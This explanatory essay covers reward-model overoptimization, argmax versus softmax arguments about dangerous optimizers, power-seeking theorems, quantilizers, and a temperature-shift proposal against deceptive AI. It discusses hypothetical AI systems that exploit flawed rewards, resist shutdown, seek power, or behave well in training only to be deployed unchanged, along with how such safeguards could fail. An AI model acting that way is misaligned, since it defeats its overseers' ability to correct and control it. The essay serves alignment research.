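Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences and then optimized against the proxies. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold reward followed these curves, with constants k and m that differ between the methods:

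- best-of-n: d·(k − m·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(k − m·log d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall. By these formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the divergence at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the decline. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold reward depended only on the divergence reached.

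Independent normal errors can't produce such a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depended on the true value, because the reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, though they say Gao and colleagues' models may have had heavier tails.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeat the experiment at a larger scale and add what the 2022 curves lacked, a law for the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and the optimizer learns about them from M pairwise comparisons. With a divergence of at most K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

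σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on K is the one for normal rewards given above. The limit on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the optimizer can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws. For σ = p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases the data limit from 3.8 to 5.2. Divergence beyond about log(pM) has no further benefit.

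They tested the data part of the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each M, they found the highest gold reward over all n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant, though √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. Exponential tilting gave nearly the same fits as best-of-n.

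In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, further optimization is useless but not harmful because their proxy is calibrated, meaning that each response's score is its average true reward given the comparisons. Any policy based on those comparisons therefore has equal expected true and proxy rewards. True reward can fall while the proxy rises only if some scores are too high, and for best-of-n at large n, these must be near the top of the ranking.

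Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering five tasks and 65 combinations of task and reward model, and found few declines, all in code generation. A batch of 32 responses rarely contains one from the top thousandth of scores, so these data provide little evidence about heavier optimization. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, they found one clear failure among 16 combinations of task, reward model and input format. It occurred when a reward model called Tulu was given answers to competition mathematics problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256, and answers in the top 1% of scores were correct less often than average. The decline was no longer significant when they added a placeholder for the missing question, which suggests that the unusual input format contributed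 to the failure.

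## Why do arguments about dangerous optimizers use the limiting case?

According to a well-known argument about advanced AI, a very capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would do something its designers would reject. In most versions, the agent picks the available plan that best serves its goal, so it behaves like a Boltzmann sampler at zero temperature.

Jessica Taylor starts from this picture in the abstract of her paper on quantilizers, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, reproduces in *New paper*. She calls expected utility maximizers a common model for idealized agents and gives the example of a stock-trading agent whose only goal is to make money, so it doesn't care if its trades crash the market. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) attribute a similar picture to Nick Bostrom and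 Stuart Russell, who argue that people may one day know how to build superintelligent agents that capably optimize goals in the world.

The argument has five steps:

1. A more capable agent finds plans with higher scores, so its choices approach the argmax of its objective over all available plans.
2. How unusual a plan is has no effect on the argmax, except when several plans tie for the highest score.
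3. The objective is imperfect, so some plans score higher than they would by the designers' own standards.
4. If the set of plans is large and varied, the plan with the highest score is probably one of these.
5. A sufficiently capable agent therefore carries out a plan that its designers would reject.

Step 2 is exact for a finite list, since the zero-temperature limit is q restricted to the maximizer set M. Step 4 doesn't follow from the limit, because the outcome also depends on the errors. True value keeps rising with β when errors are normal and independent of it, but a single flawed option at the top of the list can ruin the outcome. The argument therefore needs a claim about the errors, such as the one in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a large and sufficiently rich search space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies.

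### What the limit simplifies and what it hides

The argmax depends only on how the plans rank. Replacing the score with any increasing function of it leaves the top plan unchanged, but can change the probabilities at finite β. If three plans have scores of 1, 2 and 3, changing these to 1, 10 and 100 raises the odds of the best plan over the second best at β = 1 from 2.7 to e⁹⁰. The limiting case is convenient for arguments about systems that nobody has built yet, because at β = ∞ one can reason about an agent without knowing its temperature, its reference distribution or how it searches.

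The simplification leaves out how hard the top plan may be to find. Finding it by random draws takes 1/q(M) attempts on average, which is far too many for long plans. A planner that works backwards from its goal might be much faster, but probably no method is fast for every objective. Step 1 is therefore a claim about search algorithms and can't be settled from the formula for p_β.

The limit also hides the effect of the reference distribution. At finite β, a rare plan needs a score advantage large enough to outweigh its rarity, but at β = ∞ any advantage is enough.

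### Does a search over all plans select for errors?

Some alignment researchers accept the argument and conclude that nobody should build agents that take the argmax over all plans. Their reasoning starts from the optimizer's curse, which is that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. If all options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 with three options, 3.2 with a thousand and 4.9 with a million.

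These errors grow slowly, and they rarely do much harm to a person choosing among three projects. Plans that mislead the evaluator are a greater worry. Suppose the objective is the verdict of simulated people who study each plan for 5,000 years. Some possible sequence of actions would probably confuse those people into stopping early and returning an enormous score. An argmax over all sequences would select it, however rare such sequences are.

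The proposed remedy is to make an AI system value the intended goal itself, instead of building a better evaluator. In a parable that illustrates this, a mother wants her son to work hard. If he cares only about how highly she would rate his plans, then once he is clever enough he will look for plans that raise the rating without any work. He has no reason to look for them if he values hard work itself. The proposal leaves open how to give an AI system such values reliably.

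Critics object that searching for high-scoring plans is useful, so people will build systems that do it unless something else works as well. They expect an agent closer to argmax to beat a competitor with equal resources. They also point out that an agent that ignores most plans still maximizes over the rest, and that people who search very little still convince themselves of dangerous ideologies.

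The reply is that real agents consider a handful of plans and decide as they go what to think about next, rather than searching exhaustively. An agent that can predict the results of its own planning would foresee that an exhaustive search ends with a plan that scores well only because of an error in its evaluator. It would avoid that search because the plan wouldn't achieve what the agent wants.

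This reply works when the agent predicts wrongly. If a trading strategy only looks profitable, choosing it costs the agent money, so the agent has a reason to avoid searches that turn up such strategies, and a rival that runs them may well lose. But in Taylor's example the strategy does make money, and the objective leaves out the crash. The agent has made no mistake by its own standards, so neither self-reflection nor competition gives it a reason to avoid the plan. Expected reward never falls as β rises, so optimizing harder serves such an agent's objective even if the true value falls.

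The participants also disagreed about whether sampling from a generative model, conditioned on success, amounts to argmax. The tilted distribution p_β is the distribution over plans that maximizes expected reward minus 1/β times the divergence from q. Always choosing plan x has a divergence of log(1/q(x)), so the best single plan under the same objective maximizes r(x) + (1/β)·log q(x). This is the most probable plan under p_β, but it may differ from a typical draw as much as the most probable text differs from a language model's usual output.

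### Does replacing argmax with softmax weaken the argument?

In a related exchange, one side argued that argmax is the wrong model for long-range planning. They said predictions of the distant future are so noisy that picking the highest estimate mostly selects for noise, and that handling this uncertainty properly leads to something like softmax. They concluded that small errors in the objective become negligible over long horizons instead of growing. The other side answered that the argument about dangerous optimizers still holds with softmax. If a superintelligent AI with a flawed utility function estimates that staying on has vastly higher utility than shutting down, softmax gives staying on a probability near 1.

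Noise in an agent's reward estimates can produce softmax exactly. Suppose each estimate is the true reward plus independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail) with scale 1/β. An agent that picks the highest estimate then chooses each option with its softmax probability, and more noise means a lower effective β. This describes how a noisy maximizer behaves, but it doesn't show that an agent should randomize. An agent with correct beliefs about its own errors can adjust its estimates and take the option with the highest expected value, and no random choice does better on average.

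Small errors in the reward have little effect when β is low. Changing every reward by at most ε changes the odds between two options by a factor of at most exp(2βε). With ε = 0.1, this bound is 1.22 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 50. But for the same reason, an agent with a low β responds only weakly to correct differences in reward.

In the shutdown example, suppose the agent estimates that staying on is better by δ. If the two options are equally likely under q, the agent stays on with 99% probability when βδ = 4.6. If q gives staying on a probability of one in a billion, reaching 99% takes βδ = 25.3. So "vastly higher" has to mean vastly higher relative to the temperature, and by enough to outweigh the option's rarity under q.

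Which side is right therefore depends on how δ and the noise grow with the planning horizon. If the noise grows like the square root of the horizon and the benefit of staying on grows in proportion to the horizon, βδ keeps rising and softmax approaches argmax. If the benefit stays constant while the noise grows, βδ shrinks and the choice goes back to q. The softmax side fairly objected that the shutdown example assumes an AI that is already flawed and superintelligent, but the example concerns only whether softmax alone would prevent the failure.

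The softmax side also concluded that over long horizons all plans converge on empowerment (the ability to influence one's future), whatever the utility function. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* presents this as good news, because a safe AI would only have to empower people, without a detailed model of their values. It concedes that the convergence is "also independently bad news", since an altruistic AI and a selfish one would talk and act alike. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) connect empowerment to power-seeking. They study Self-AIXI, a theoretical universal agent that learns by predicting its own actions, and show that one of its terms can serve as an empowerment objective. Because agents converge on empowering themselves, someone would still have to make them care about empowering humans.

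### Power-seeking without optimality

Turner and others proved in an earlier paper that for most reward functions, optimal policies keep options open and stay alive. Turner and Tadepalli show that this tendency doesn't require optimality. In their example, Pac-Man can go left and immediately be killed by a ghost, or go right and get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and Pac-Man must survive to get the best outcome in the other four.

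The general condition is retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever it favours A, swapping the values of some outcomes makes it favour B. If n swaps do this, and they never produce the same arrangement of values from different starting arrangements, then at least n times as many arrangements favour B as favour A. In the example, n is 2. The theorem covers maximizers, minimizers, Boltzmann samplers, best-of-n and satisficers (which pick at random among all outcomes whose value is above a threshold).

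The formula for softmax shows what temperature changes here:

| β | Survival if death has utility 10 | Survival if death has utility 5 | Survival if death has utility 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.99995 | 0.67 |
| ∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Each outcome has each utility equally often, so the average probability of survival is two thirds at every β. The tendency to survive comes from the number of outcomes that require survival, and β only determines how strongly the choice depends on the utilities. As Turner and Tadepalli point out, even an agent that picks outcomes at random has this tendency, so the tendency alone doesn't make an agent dangerous.

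"Most" refers to rearrangements of a given set of values, not to the probability that a real designer or training process would produce such values. The results for Boltzmann samplers and quantilizers also assume a uniform distribution over outcomes. Suppose instead that q gives death a probability of 0.98 and each fruit 0.01. Death is more likely than survival in all six arrangements when β is below about 0.45. Survival is more likely in two of them when β is between 0.45 and 0.92, and in four when β is higher. A soft optimizer with a uniform q still favors survival in most arrangements, but one that stays close to a well-chosen q may not.

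Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, a tendency that holds in the limit also holds after finite time. This is easy to prove for softmax over a finite list without ties. A set of values has only finitely many rearrangements, and each clear preference in the limit also holds for all β above some finite threshold, so the largest of these thresholds works for every rearrangement. No single threshold works for every set of values, because near-ties can require an arbitrarily large β.

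A retargetable procedure's behavior also depends on what it is retargetable over. Suppose that four of the player's five starting actions in the video game Montezuma's Revenge led to death. A procedure retargetable over actions would tend to choose a fatal one, since four of the five are fatal. But a procedure retargetable over final outcomes would tend to survive and leave the first room, because the player can reach far more game screens from outside it.

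An algorithm must also be good enough to be retargetable over outcomes. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never leaves the first room, so no choice of reward can direct it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world. They say that their results don't prove this and don't apply to agents that can't be retargeted. They also say that the tendency is not a concern if the AI is aligned with human interests.

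### A limit on expected harm

Taylor's quantilizer relies on q to keep dangerous plans rare. Let Q be its distribution when it samples from the top fraction f of q, and let c(x) ≥ 0 be the harm that option x does. The designers don't need to know c. Since Q(x) is never more than q(x)/f,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/f) · Σ q(x)·c(x) = E_q[c] / f.

A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of q, and one that samples from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. If q imitates a person who causes a disaster once in a million actions, the top-1% quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, while a hard optimizer might pick the rotten one.

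No other sampler with this guarantee gets a higher expected reward. A sampler that multiplied some option's probability by more than 1/f would break the bound for the cost function that is positive only on that option. The guarantee therefore caps every probability ratio at 1/f. Expected reward is highest under this cap when the sampler gives each option, from the top-ranked down, as much probability as the cap allows until the total reaches 1.

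A Boltzmann sampler multiplies the probability of x by exp(β·r(x))/Z(β). If all rewards lie within a range R, this factor is at most exp(β·R), which is already 22,000 for β = 10 and R = 1. If rewards have no maximum, the factor has no limit at any positive β. Suppose rewards under q are normal with variance 1, and compare a Boltzmann sampler at β = 3 with a quantilizer that has the same divergence from q, 4.5 nats:

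| | Boltzmann, β = 3 | Quantilizer, f = 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 3.0 | 2.63 |
| Largest factor on any probability | no limit | 90 |
| Factor on the chance of a reward above 6 | 1.4 million | 90 |
| Factor on the chance of a reward above 9 | 9 billion | 90 |

If harmful plans are the ones with extreme rewards, the quantilizer gives up about an eighth of the reward for a far smaller risk. Limiting the divergence alone is a weak safeguard, because an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under q can have a 24% chance under a distribution within 4.5 nats of q. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* says that the KL penalty in language-model training already keeps a policy close to a base policy, and that Taylor's contribution is the optimality theorem.

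### Where the guarantee runs out

The cap applies to each decision separately, so a quantilizer that makes k decisions can multiply the probability of a whole sequence by up to 1/f^k. For example, suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and both are equally likely under q. No single trade can become more than twice as likely as under q. But if another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the result as a program, a million trades could encode dangerous software that q would almost never produce.

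The bound of 1/f still holds over repeated decisions if the total harm is the sum of harms that each depend on one decision. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an assumption of this kind to extend quantilization to Markov decision processes. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization in this setting. The trading program violates the assumption, so the bound is not guaranteed for it.

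The guarantee is also useless if q is already harmful. MIRI mentions the case where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of harm and the other half do 1,000 units of good. The average harm is 500, so the bound for the top 10% is 5,000, more than any single action can do. *When to use quantilization* therefore assumes that the reward covers the mistakes the demonstrator often makes. It argues that teachers may forget some possible failures when they write a reward, but should not leave out those they often commit themselves. Without an assumption like this, an adversarial reward could defeat any strategy.

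An agent that settles for a good enough result might get it by building a maximizer. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under q. *Embedded Agency* argues in response that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing after it improves itself, or to make its successor a quantilizer. It also raises the problems of finding a trustworthy q and choosing f. The choice of f is hard because lowering it seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

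### Choosing how hard to optimize

Research on soft optimization tries to answer the question about f by tying it to the accuracy of the proxy reward. Suppose that tests on samples from q show that the proxy overestimates true value by at most e on average, counting underestimates as zero. The overestimate is never negative, so the harm bound applies to it, and the expected true value is at least

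E_Q[r] − e/f.

If proxy rewards under q are normal with variance 1 and e is 0.01, the guarantee is as follows:

| f | Expected proxy reward | Largest average overestimate | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2.6% | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.6 |

The guarantee is highest at about f = 2.6%, and a more accurate proxy would justify a smaller f. The 2.6% is a worst-case figure, since the true value may keep rising as f falls well below that. Anyone who believes it does will be tempted to lower f, which is a practical weakness of the approach. The tests also don't cover options that q never produces.

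Another idea is to let the agent maximize expected true value given what it knows about its errors. If its beliefs are correct, this is the best policy and needs no softness, but small mistakes in those beliefs can matter a lot. Suppose the agent believes that true value and error are both normal with variance 1, so that a proxy reward of 6 implies an expected true value of 3. If 1% of options actually have errors with a standard deviation of 10, then 91% of the options that score 6 are from this group, and the average true value of all options that score 6 is only 0.34. Adding beliefs about how reliable the agent's beliefs are would face the same problem, because those could be mistaken too.

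Some soft optimization is unintended. Stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, a basic method for training neural networks, doesn't settle exactly at a smooth minimum of the loss. The parameters keep moving around the minimum, with an approximately normal distribution whose variance is proportional to the step size. This softness is in how training minimizes the loss, but a network trained this way could still plan by something close to argmax.

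### Training at one temperature and acting at another

A 2025 proposal changes the sampling temperature to counter deceptive AI systems, which behave well in training only so that they will be deployed unchanged. In its toy model, a value function scores future states, and the agent picks actions by softmax over the scores. The value function is consistent at β = 1, meaning that each state's score is the average score of the states that follow, weighted by the action probabilities at that β. The agent then acts at β = 0.5 while training continues.

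Suppose a deceptive agent can take one action that leads to the deployment it wants, worth 1 to it, or another worth 0. Its value function predicts an average of 0.73, which is correct for softmax sampling at β = 1, but the agent is sampled at β = 0.5 and averages only 0.62. Sampling at a lower β than the prediction is based on always makes the prediction too high, because expected reward rises with β whenever the options differ in value. The proposal conjectures that continued training would weaken the parts of the model that make these wrong predictions. An aligned agent would escape this because it cares about the states it reaches during training, so its values can adjust to them.

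The main objection is that training makes a value function only approximately consistent. The value function gets almost no training on states that are very rare at β = 1, so it can be badly wrong there. When the agent later meets many such states, it could infer that the temperature has changed and behave differently. The proposal's defender replied that training is unlikely to produce such a contrived value function.

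The two temperatures must also be close together for the agent to stay useful. Suppose a plan takes 50 steps, and at each step the right action scores 5 higher than the only alternative. The agent completes the plan 71% of the time at β = 1 and 2% of the time at β = 0.5. These rates are the same whether the plan is deceptive or what the agent's designers asked for.
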